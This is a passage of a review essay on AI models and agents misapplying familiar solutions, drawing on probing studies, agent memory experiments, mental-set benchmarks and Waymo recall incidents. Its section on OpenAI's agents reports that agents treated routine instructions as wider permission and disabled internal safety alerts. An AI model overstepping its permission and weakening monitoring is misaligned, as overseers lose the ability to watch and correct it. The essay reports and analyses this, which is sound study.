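The researchers then added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model was answering. Pushing towards reasoning improved performance on reasoning questions, and pushing the other way improved it on recall questions, so the direction has some influence on the answers. But the researchers used their knowledge of each question's type to choose which way to push, and they tuned the strength of the push on similar questions. The result doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to choose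 between reasoning and recall.

The direction might also reflect the wording of the questions. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this in a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual ones of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups perfectly. A simple classifier using only which words each question contained did almost as well, ranking a random reasoning question above a random factual one 99% of the time. Perfect separation is therefore weak evidence that the direction has anything to do with reasoning. Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further on mathematics. The groups were still perfectly separable, but the direction had shifted a great deal, so a detector built on the old direction might stop working after more training. Nabi did not try to change the model's answers.

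*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports the effects of switching off parts of a model that were active during either recall or reasoning. Switching off the parts linked to recall sharply reduced accuracy on factual questions and left reasoning unaffected, while switching off the parts linked to reasoning did the opposite. General damage to the model would not easily explain both results, but the experiment used only 30 questions of each kind.

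Misapplied solutions may not fit the division between recall and reasoning. A model that gives seven crossings for the large boat has recalled a procedure, and carrying it out looks like reasoning. The same is true of a model that calculates Fibonacci numbers for infertile rabbits. A signal that separates arithmetic from questions about capital cities could class both failures as reasoning. A more direct experiment would be to run a model on the original and altered versions of a puzzle, copy the activations for the deciding condition from a successful attempt into a failed one, and see whether the answer changed.

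### What counts as surface for a model

All of this work assumes that researchers know which features are superficial. For people, these are mainly the things a problem mentions, such as wolves, boats and X-rays. A model might treat other features as familiar. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) offers some evidence about which ones.

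Researchers taught people and small language models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences, such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___". One set of nouns always did the blorking and another was always blorked. They then tested passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___". Anyone who knows how English passives work can tell, even without knowing what the verb means, that the nouns must swap places.

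In one experiment, the invented verb "blork" described white things acting on red things, which matches no English verb. In another, buildings blorked vehicles, which loosely matches a few uncommon verbs such as "house" and "shelter". In both experiments, human participants did about as well with passive sentences as with active ones, but every model did worse with passives. In a third experiment, people blorked drinks, so the verb resembled "drink" or "sip". Several models, including BERT and Llama 3.2 1B, did at least as well with passives as with actives in this experiment. GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Pythia still did worse with passives, although some models that failed with "blorked" succeeded with other invented verbs.

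The choice of nouns was an intervention, and it suggests that these models extended the verb to a new kind of sentence mainly when the verb's meaning resembled that of one they already knew. The comparison with people is limited because Wilson and Frank left out participants who hadn't learned the active sentences well, and ran the third experiment only on models. None of the models had more than about 3 billion weights, so larger ones may handle the passive better.

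In this task, the answer depends on the grammatical form, not on the resemblance to "drink". The meaning of the nouns is therefore a surface feature by definition, even though people usually think of meaning as the deeper part of language. A model could treat two problems as alike because they are about similar things, even if they share almost no words.

This is compatible with the finding of Shaib and colleagues that a sentence pattern alone could steer a model towards an answer, because a pattern can work as a cue without the model having a general rule about it. In their experiment, the pattern had accompanied one topic throughout training, so the model needed only to associate the two. Wilson and Frank's models had to apply a grammatical relation to a verb that had never appeared in the passive in their training data, and associations with familiar sentences could help them do that only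 if the verb resembled one from training.

Changing the words of a problem may therefore not be enough to remove a familiar cue. A river puzzle with a fox, a hen and a sack of corn shares few nouns with the original but is still about a predator, its prey and something the prey will eat. Malek and colleagues made a much larger change in meaning when they replaced chameleons with football supporters. If similar meaning prompts the old solution, errors should fall as the setting becomes less similar in meaning to the original, even when every version changes the same number of words.

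## Tests of agents that reuse stored experience

When an agent keeps its past tasks in an external memory, researchers can see which ones it retrieved for a new task. This makes a misapplied solution easier to trace than one that comes from the model's weights.

### How an agent finds an old task

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the usual cycle:

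1. After a task, the agent stores the request together with the steps it took.
2. When a new request arrives, the software compares it with the stored requests and picks the few most similar.
3. It puts those records in the prompt as examples, and the model works on the new task.
4. The agent may then store the new request and its steps for later use.

The simplest way to compare two requests is to count their words. Each request becomes a vector with one entry for every word, and the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

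cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b is the dot product, and |a| is the length of vector a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two requests with no words in common score 0, and two with exactly the same words score 1.

Suppose an agent has stored the steps for "move a living thing to the red box" and now has to "move a nonliving thing to the red box". Each request has eight distinct words, so each vector has a length of √8. They share seven words, so their dot product is 7 and their similarity is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. A third request, "carry one animal into this crimson crate", means nearly the same as the stored one but shares no words with it, so it scores 0. The search would retrieve the stored steps for the nonliving thing, where they are wrong, but not for the animal, where they would help. The first stage of MAC/FAC has a similar weakness because it also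 compares counts.

Most agents now compare meanings instead. They use embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers like those Jang and colleagues used on reasoning traces. "Crimson crate" and "red box" should then score as similar even though they share no words. Opposites are harder to separate, because a sentence and its negation have the same topic and nearly the same wording.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine embedding models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight rated it closer to its negation than to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth rated the two equally close. One model gave the negation a similarity score of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

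Embeddings did better in a larger test. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models placed them closer together than a sentence and its negation in 77% of cases. When people had rated the two sentences as somewhat less similar, the negation was closer about half the time. The embeddings therefore separated sentences with opposite meanings about as much as sentences that differed in detail.

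A reversal of meaning can be even harder to detect from similarity scores in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a long sentence about research grants that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one version raised the similarity to 0.98.

A stricter similarity threshold may not help. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) built a large database of Turkish synonyms and report in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* that raising the threshold often fails to separate opposites. In the polar bear example, a threshold of 0.9 would have kept the negation and rejected the paraphrase.

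### A stored procedure for the opposite goal

This weakness can hurt performance when an agent acts on what it retrieves. In *STRATA*, Hermes, an open-source agent with a built-in memory, followed the wrong procedure when it had to find a living thing. It scored −100 on this type of task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers designed their own memory system, also called STRATA, to make such mix-ups less likely. It labels each procedure with tags for the operation and the object, and scores a stored procedure against a new task as

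score = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × purpose + 0.30 × tags + 0.05 × shared words.

The first two terms are embedding similarities, one for what the procedure does and one for when to use it. The third is the number of tags the two share divided by the number of distinct tags across both.

For example, "heat the tin" and "cool the tin" share the tag for tin but not the one for the operation, so they have one tag in common out of three. If the other measures are all 0.9, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × ⅓, or 0.73, compared with 0.93 if the tags were identical. The difference in tags lowers the wrong procedure's ranking, but its score is still far above the 0.35 minimum for including a procedure in the prompt. If the memory holds nothing better, an agent asked to cool the tin still receives the instructions for heating it.

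STRATA therefore also adds contrast links between procedures with opposite operations. When the search retrieves one, the prompt also includes the other and a warning not to confuse them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average score on ScienceWorld was 78.7 without these links, 89.8 when the researchers placed them by hand, and 96.7 when a rule added them for every pair on a list of opposites. An agent with no memory scored 80.6, so memory without the links did not improve the score.

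The links also raised the score on ALFWorld, a simulated household, from 89.5 to 98.6. They added only 1.8 points on a web-browsing test, where opposite operations are rare. This suggests that the links helped by preventing confusion, since extra text in the prompt alone would have been just as likely to help with browsing.

The experiment doesn't show that contrast links would have prevented Hermes's failure. The researchers tested the links only within their own system, and their list of opposites had two pairs, heat/cool and create/delete, but not living/nonliving. ScienceWorld had only 23 tasks, so a few failures could change the average noticeably.

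### Copying what the search returns

Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to follow the records they retrieve, even though a model could read a poor match and decide not to use it. The more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since similar requests often have similar correct answers.

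A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers started three agents with a small set of records and changed only which new records each agent kept. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the success rates.

| New records kept | Health-record queries | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
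| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct ones | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every new record did worse than agents that added no new records, because they repeated old mistakes and then stored the results as new examples. Keeping only correct records more than doubled the success rate on the health-record queries. But the researchers identified the correct records by comparing them with the known answers, which an agent in actual use wouldn't have.

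Most of the harm in this experiment came from records that were already wrong when stored. Xiong and colleagues use the term misaligned experience replay for a different problem, in which a correct record doesn't suit the new task. To reduce it, they deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. Together with selective storage, this raised the success rate by an average of 10 percentage points compared with keeping every record.

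### Coding and household tasks

Records of successful work can also cause failures in a new setting. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents records from other kinds of programming tasks. Some agents received raw logs of commands and their results, and others short general lessons drawn from past runs.

GPT-5-mini solved an average of 52.3% of tasks within three attempts without memory, 53.4% with raw logs and 56.0% with general lessons. The raw logs lowered its score on two of the six tests, from 31.5% to 27.0% and from 66.7% to 58.3%.

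The researchers also looked at tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three main patterns. Sometimes a record that only looked relevant led the agent to make false assumptions. Sometimes a remembered testing routine made the agent confident in work that didn't meet the requirements. In other cases, the agent applied a good practice from one project to a task that needed a different approach. For example, one agent carried over a way of writing files in the language R to a C++ task, where it didn't work.

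General lessons probably did better because they contained fewer details that could be wrong for the new task. Most of their benefit came from advice about how to work, such as inspecting the files before editing them, and only 5.5% came from reusing an algorithm. Advice to inspect the files applies to almost any project, whereas a specific command may depend on the language or library version.

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop in ALFWorld. A model with 14 billion weights completed 72.4% of 134 household tasks without stored records, but only 20.1% when given full records of successful runs of similar tasks.

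The cause was that the records, which came from an earlier setup, used different wording for some commands. When the researchers corrected the wording in 19 of the 877 lines, the success rate rose to 82.1%. Shortening the records to about 2,000 tokens without correcting them gave a success rate of only 23.1%, so length wasn't the main problem.

This is still misapplication, and the form of the commands determined whether it occurred. The correction more than restored the lost performance without changing the search results. An investigator who saw only the fall from 72.4% to 20.1% might have concluded that the search was retrieving the wrong tasks.

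The old records also reduced GPT-5.4-mini's success rate, from 78.4% to 59.7%. They turned 38 successes into failures and 13 failures into successes, an imbalance too large to be ordinary variation between runs. In contrast, freshly collected records raised the 14-billion-weight model's success rate from 72.4% to 79.9%.

A changed environment can have the same effect as changed commands. *MemTransfer* (2026) tested agents in a simulated warehouse and found that memories could work well from the original starting point but fail badly when conditions changed, for example if a remembered route was out of date.

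### Stored history and mental sets

The records in these studies described particular tasks, but a history of similar successes can also create a mental set. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,050 long conversations, each ending in a question that a model could answer without the history.

Some of the conversations resemble Luchins's water jars. In one, the user asks the model to make 24 from sets of four numbers, and the four basic arithmetic operations are enough for every set except the last. That set is 4, 1, 1 and 1, which needs a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Gemini 3 Flash found this answer without the earlier conversation, but with it the model kept trying the basic operations. In another conversation, the model has to use a strict template for reports from a production system. The user then asks for a single voltage reading as a plain number,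 for a quick local check, and the model fills in the whole template.

The researchers scored answers for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. Across all the questions, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 85.2% without memory and 60.7% with the full history. Qwen3-30B fell from 81.8% to 71.0%. Four systems that compress or select memories also lowered both models' scores, by at least 11 points.

Control conversations showed that the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. On a set of questions about leaving an old task behind, Gemini's answers scored 97% for correctness without a history, 98% with a harmless history and 45% with one that established the old habit.

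In another comparison, both histories said that one child had a rare condition that made adrenaline dangerous. The question was about a different, otherwise healthy child with a severe allergic reaction, for whom adrenaline is the right treatment. The model recommended adrenaline for the second child when the earlier user had calmly corrected its advice, but not when that user had abused it for suggesting adrenaline. On questions of this type, removing the abuse raised the correctness score from 66% to 91%.

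Some of the other failures may come from reasonable readings of the conversation. The usual rules of the 24 game don't allow factorials, and a model that sees several examples without them could infer that those rules apply. The plain-number request is clearer, because the user says it isn't for production. Wang and colleagues wrote these conversations to cause failures, so the scores show how badly memory can mislead a model, but not how often it does.

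### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Examples in the current conversation can influence a model in the same way, without any search. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tests this by adapting an experiment on people. Some of its arithmetic problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, need several steps. Others, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, have a shortcut, because the sevens cancel and the answer is 5 + 9.

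The researchers expected models that had first seen the longer problems to miss the shortcut, but found little sign of this. GPT-4o's accuracy on the shortcut problems rose from two in six to four in six after it had seen the longer ones, and the number of steps in its correct answers stayed the same. With six problems in each condition, one answer changes the score by 17 percentage points. The long method also solves every shortcut problem, so even a strong effect would have shown a mental set, not misapplication in the strict sense.

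In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects when the conversation contained a wrong answer. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% after five turns containing a wrong answer from the model, and by 45% when the user suggested one. On questions about shapes, it fell by 37% and 39%, respectively.

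Each model had failed its coding problems on the first attempt, so the results may not hold for easier problems. But seven smaller models also tended to repeat wrong answers that the researchers had picked at random. On difficult science questions with four options, after ten turns with the same wrong answer, at least 75% of each model's errors repeated that answer. Choosing evenly among the wrong options would have given about 33%.

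Repeating an answer to the same question isn't quite the same as misapplying a solution to a new one. When the user suggested the answer, the model may also have been agreeing with the user. But the researchers found that a correct example could narrow a model's choices too. They showed the models a working solution to each of five programming problems and asked for 50 more. After seeing the example over five turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program all 50 times for three of the problems. Without the example, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those problems.

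Training can reduce this effect. When Nam and colleagues put wrong answers into the training conversations, small models became 43% to 60% more accurate in misleading conversations than models given ordinary training with rewards for correct answers. The training didn't reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. A model that had learned to reject every earlier answer would also do well in the misleading conversations, because all the earlier answers in them were wrong.

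### How much of the harm is misapplication

Agents sometimes fail on a task they solved before, even without memory, so not every failure that follows a retrieved record is caused by the record. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times without memory on eight sets of tasks. They then calculated Regression, the share of the tasks it usually solved that went wrong in later runs. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a Regression of 9.7%.

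They also asked a language model to find the cause of 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved all three times without memory. It found no link to anything in memory in 48% of them. It attributed 20% to following a wrong lesson, 12% to applying a valid lesson outside its scope, and the rest to misusing a valid lesson or overlooking a better one.

Only about one in eight failures was therefore a clear case of misapplying a sound lesson. The true share could be higher, because the judge relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the agent's decisions.

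Memory also helped more often than it hurt. The agent averaged 79.5% without memory, between 80.3% and 81.7% with three existing memory systems, and 87.0% with a simple list of lessons, each stating when to use it. In the *STRATA* experiments, six of the seven memory systems, all but Hermes, beat the agent without memory on every test and with both models. An average gain matters less, however, if the few failures are serious, as when an agent repeats a deletion that was safe only the first time.

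### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how five remedies changed average scores. The tests and models differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Tested on | No memory | Memory without the remedy | Memory with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast links | ScienceWorld | 80.6 | 78.7 | 96.7 |
| Correcting outdated commands | ALFWorld | 72.4 | 20.1 | 82.1 |
| Links from lessons to their evidence | Eight sets of tasks | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
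| Rewriting records to suit the new task | Three coding tests | 58.4 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Having a model choose the records | Three coding tests | 58.4 | 63.0 | 59.8 |

Each of the two largest gains came from a remedy for one known fault, involving opposite operations in the first case and old commands in the second. People had to supply the opposites or the corrections, so neither remedy would catch a mismatch that nobody had anticipated.

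A more general approach is to link lessons to their evidence. In WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues, each lesson links to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. The agent is prompted to open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. For example, an existing memory system had stored the incorrect rule that a household task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp. The record of the original run contradicted this rule, so an agent with access to the record could have found the error.

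WikiTrace reduced Regression from 6.5% to 4.5% compared with giving the agent the same lessons without links. Failures caused by applying valid lessons outside their scope fell from 11 to six. The agent changed its plan in 43% of the runs in which it opened the evidence. Each task cost about 17% more. The instruction to check may explain some of the improvement, since WikiTrace also did better in runs where the agent never opened a record.

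*CAVE-Mem* (2026) proposes storing each piece of experience with explicit conditions for when it applies and when it doesn't, and using no memory when nothing fits. But the lessons in Lee and colleagues' comparison already stated when to use them, and the agent still misapplied some. Writing down the conditions therefore isn't enough if the agent doesn't check them against the new task.

Wang and colleagues tried prompting models to make this check, with warnings about four ways memory can mislead them. On a sample of their questions, the prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's scores by 11 to 15 points, depending on the memory system, but Qwen3-30B's by only 3 to 4. The four warnings matched the four kinds of question in the test, which probably helped. The prompt didn't lower scores on an ordinary memory test, so the models hadn't simply stopped using their memories.

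More careful selection doesn't always help, as the last two rows of the table show. Kim and colleagues had a model pick the three most useful records from 20 candidates, or rewrite the retrieved records for the new task. Both methods did worse than taking the three closest matches. The researchers suggest it is hard to tell at the start of a long task what knowledge the agent will need later.

### Why correct lessons can still fail to transfer

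Removing every wrong lesson would not be enough either. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents draw lessons only from failed attempts, without access to the correct answers. The researchers then checked the lessons by hand and kept only the correct ones.

The correct lessons modestly improved the agents' success when they retried the tasks they had failed, in all five combinations of agent and test. On new tasks, the agents did no better with the lessons than without them in four of the five combinations. The lessons were accurate but too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

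Agents also made lessons too broad. In 20% to 35% of the updates that the researchers reviewed, depending on the agent and test, the agent dropped a condition from a lesson or stated it too confidently. One turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". Agents misapply lessons that have lost their conditions and miss chances to use lessons that are too narrow. An agent that writes its own lessons has to judge which details of a single run mattered, but that run may not contain enough information to tell.

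In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, lessons from successful attempts transferred better than lessons from failed ones. Lee and colleagues found the reverse on two tests, where lessons from failed runs alone helped more than those from successful runs alone, and using both worked best. One difference is that Lee and colleagues' system had access to which runs had failed when it wrote the lessons. This can't fully explain the reversal, because telling Zhao and colleagues' agents how they had done improved transfer only slightly.

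Lessons from failures were also riskier. On both tests, when Lee and colleagues' agent had only these lessons and no links to the original records, it failed more than 9% of the tasks it usually solved. This was its worst result with any set of lessons. Access to the records reduced the failure rate to 7.1% on one test and 8.9% on the other.

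## Incidents in deployed systems

The agents with memory failed in simulated homes and test suites, where researchers could rerun the same task without the stored records. When a system fails in public use, outsiders often have little more than the company's account, but they can still check it against the four-part test for misapplication.

A model solving a written puzzle is given the size of the boat in the text, but a driverless car has to detect that a lane is closed before it can take the closure into account. A car that misses the closure may behave just like one that detects it but gives it too little weight.

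### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, twice recalled its driving software because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA using information from Waymo, covers that spring's incidents. Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction.

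Waymo attributed the May events to the software wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that recognised the zone but moved over to avoid another hazard would have misapplied a manoeuvre that is usually right, while failing to recognise the zone would be enough to explain why a car drove in. The Phoenix cars had not recognised the closure signs, so a perception failure is the simpler explanation there. In the filing, Waymo didn't separate the seven Bay Area cars by cause.

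The record therefore supports most of the test. The cars drove regularly on open freeways, the closure changed what they should do, and they kept driving as if the lanes were open. But a perception fault would produce the same record.

Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city that had them. The new incidents suggest that the summer's changes had not dealt with every cause, but they do not show which cause remained.

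### A police traffic break

The day after three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, another tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

The source problem is most likely ordinary slow traffic, which drivers are often allowed to overtake. The deciding condition is that the police were driving slowly on purpose to keep everyone behind them. This reading explains why the car tried to overtake but not why it used the shoulder, which would normally be wrong in ordinary slow traffic too. The car may instead have treated the police vehicles as an obstruction to steer around, failed to recognise them as police, or had no rule in its software for a rolling roadblock. Its movements fit all of these explanations, so they support the deciding condition but little else in the test.

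### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some Waymo cars stalled and added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

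A workable procedure can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than they can be answered. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the company can answer 60 requests a minute. No backlog builds up if 50 arrive each minute, but if 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits five minutes at a junction.

Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. The episode fits the test well if the procedure counts as the learned solution, because it had worked before in similar outages but was unsuitable for the number of requests in this one. But Waymo had chosen the procedure and kept it as the fleet grew, so the company misapplied it more than the software did. Individual cars also seem to have lacked the information needed to distinguish this outage from smaller ones, since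 Waymo's remedy included sending them more details of regional outages.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that such vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. By this simpler explanation, the stalled cars were following their design.

### School buses

Waymo has published a more specific technical cause for a fault involving school buses. Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on before the lights had stopped flashing and the arm had retracted.

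NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and then make the car drive on to get out of the way.

This case matches the test most closely. In the source problem, a car is holding up a bus and should move. A stopped school bus looks similar, but its flashing lights and stop arm mean that the car has to stay where it is. The car moved, as it should have in the source problem. It had already begun to yield, so the software had responded to the bus before the other rule took over. Models in the ReasoningTrap tests similarly registered a condition and then returned to the familiar solution.

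According to the filing, the feature for priority vehicles existed before the fault, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the new predictions led it to register the car as being in the way. The fault could therefore have begun with a wrong prediction, to which the software applied a sound rule. But the rule evidently lacked an exception it needed, because Waymo's remedy also changed the order of priorities so that staying still for a school bus now outranks getting out of the way.

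The filing doesn't specify whether the feature was learned from data or written by engineers. If engineers wrote the rule by hand, the missing exception is a design error more than misapplied learning. It is also unclear whether this fault explains every case. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that school officials in Austin counted at least five more illegal passes after the update. The update reached the fleet gradually, between 5 and 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet. If they did, the remedy was incomplete or there was a second cause.

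In a recall over flooding, cars on faster roads could also detect a flooded lane that might be impassable but slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars responded weakly to a known hazard, but the filing does not identify another solution that the software was applying instead. An inadequate rule for floods would be enough to explain the behavior.

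### The crash record

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers notes. These repeated mistakes in one unusual situation are compatible with that figure, because unusual situations contribute little to an overall rate. Similarly, rare exceptions add little to a model's average loss during training.

A review of crashes alone can also miss a fault completely. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the school bus fault but no collisions. The fault was still dangerous, because the rule exists to protect children whom a driver may not see in time.

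### OpenAI's agents

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given and had weakened a safety monitoring system. The company had no satisfying explanation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts*. The agents may have applied a habit from tasks where such changes were allowed, in which case the difference they missed would be the limit of their permission. But there is no evidence that they learned this behaviour on earlier tasks where it was appropriate, and an unclear instruction or a strong push to finish the task could explain it equally well.

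### How often it happens, and why

Incident reports rarely include the number of times the system handled the same situation correctly. Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The failure rate would be 1.1% if they met 1,000 closures in that time, or 0.011% if they met 100,000. For the San Francisco outage, Waymo reported how many dark signals its cars crossed but not how many cars stalled.

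Public incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. A car that blocks a junction or tries to pass the police is likely to end up on video. By contrast, the first known case of the school bus fault led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, has argued that Waymo should disclose much more about its incidents.

Wrong answers from chatbots are even easier to miss. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. In 79% of the failures they found, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, so a count of complaints would have missed them. When they replaced the 2024-era answers with answers from three newer models, they found far fewer failures, but most were still invisible.

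More accurate incident counts would not be enough to identify the cause. For the freeway closures, Waymo could replay a recorded scene in simulation and label the lane as closed in the software's internal map. If the simulated car still drove in, a failure to recognise the closure could not fully explain the error. A company can run this kind of test on its own system, but a regulator or journalist with only a description of the event cannot.

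### A quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. Sampling ordinary use at random avoids the bias towards dramatic incidents. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, used a language model to answer set questions about each conversation. The Stanford researchers received only grouped results, to protect users' privacy.

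The tool found friction in 49.7% of the conversations. The researchers define friction as anything that slows or impedes the user's progress towards a goal, which includes wrong answers but also vague requests and rounds of clarification. The figure is therefore not an error rate. The tool then described the main source of friction in its own words and grouped similar descriptions. None of the sources that the paper reports is a misapplied solution, but such an error could end up under most of them:

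| Reported source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | How a misapplied solution could end up there |
|---|---|---|
| Vague request that the model then misinterprets | 42.0% | The model answers the famous version of a loosely worded puzzle |
| Limit of the model's abilities | 28.5% | The model fails an altered problem, though it can solve the original |
| Vague request | 18.8% | The user never says that the car has to be at the car wash |
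| Hallucination | 8.3% | The model adds a river and a wolf that nobody mentioned |
| Hostile intent of the user | 0.6% | Unlikely |

Other causes on the model's side account for the remaining 1.8%. The tool's categories can obscure the distinction between misapplied solutions and plain factual errors. For example, the tool is instructed to file outdated programming syntax from an AI under "Incorrect or outdated information", which would also contain plain factual errors. But code that worked in an old version of a language and fails in a new one may well be a misapplied solution, since whether it works depends on the version.

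Adding a category for misapplied solutions would only partly solve this. A transcript contains the target problem but usually not the source problem, so the tool would have to guess which familiar problem the model had in effect answered and whether the model could solve it. The tool itself can also miss a condition that decides the answer. If it misses that the car must be at the car wash, and the user doesn't object, it will probably record no friction in the conversation.

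The accuracy of the existing categories is uncertain too. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations, and the tool's labels at first matched human labels 56% of the time. They then reworded the questions until all the labels matched on those same conversations, so the final agreement gives little indication of how well the questions work on others. Their sample also excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which Claude acts as an agent. In those products, a misapplied solution can change a user's files before anyone has read the answer.

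## How well misapplied reasoning can be detected

A misapplied solution may have none of the contradictions, invented facts or signs of doubt that often help people spot a bad answer. In the seven-crossing plan for the farmer's large boat, every crossing is possible and the goat and cabbage stay safe throughout, so someone who checks the plan line by line will find no mistake. The plan is wrong only because the question says the boat is large, which makes seven crossings unnecessary.

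The model may not signal any doubt either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six AI labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, how confident they were in their answers. They gave many of their wrong answers with high confidence. No model declined to answer, although the scoring gave no credit for declining.

### Changing the question

The most direct check is to change the condition that determines the answer and see whether the model's answer changes too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this with school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They chose problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing any reasoning, so it might have memorised the answers. They then changed one number so that the old answer was wrong. They also paraphrased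 the original problems, which should leave the answer unchanged.

The table gives the English results for three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A problem counts if any of ten attempts gave the answer in question.

| Model size (weights) | Old answer after a number changed: no reasoning → reasoning | Right answer after a paraphrase: no reasoning → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% → 25% | 70% → 100% |
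| 14 billion | 27% → 16% | 86% → 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% → 20% | 81% → 99% |

The models still gave the old answer fairly often, though less often when they could reason. These rates overstate the problem, because one match in ten attempts is enough to count and the correct answer hadn't changed in about 10% of the edited problems. Anyone using this check has to confirm that the edit changes the correct answer.

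Paraphrase tests can wrongly suggest memorisation. In Swahili, the smallest model solved only 35% of the paraphrased problems even with reasoning, but its weak Swahili could explain that as well as memorisation could. The drop without reasoning is also partly a selection effect, because the researchers picked problems the model had just solved, and it would probably have failed some of them on a second try even with the same wording.

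Models are more sensitive to wording on famous problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) disguised well-known probability puzzles without changing their structure, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. It also reversed the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant does better by switching doors, so that staying was right. Several models still recommended switching. Neither check can replace the other, because the disguised puzzles exposed failures to use a known solution where it applied and the reversed one exposed misapplication.

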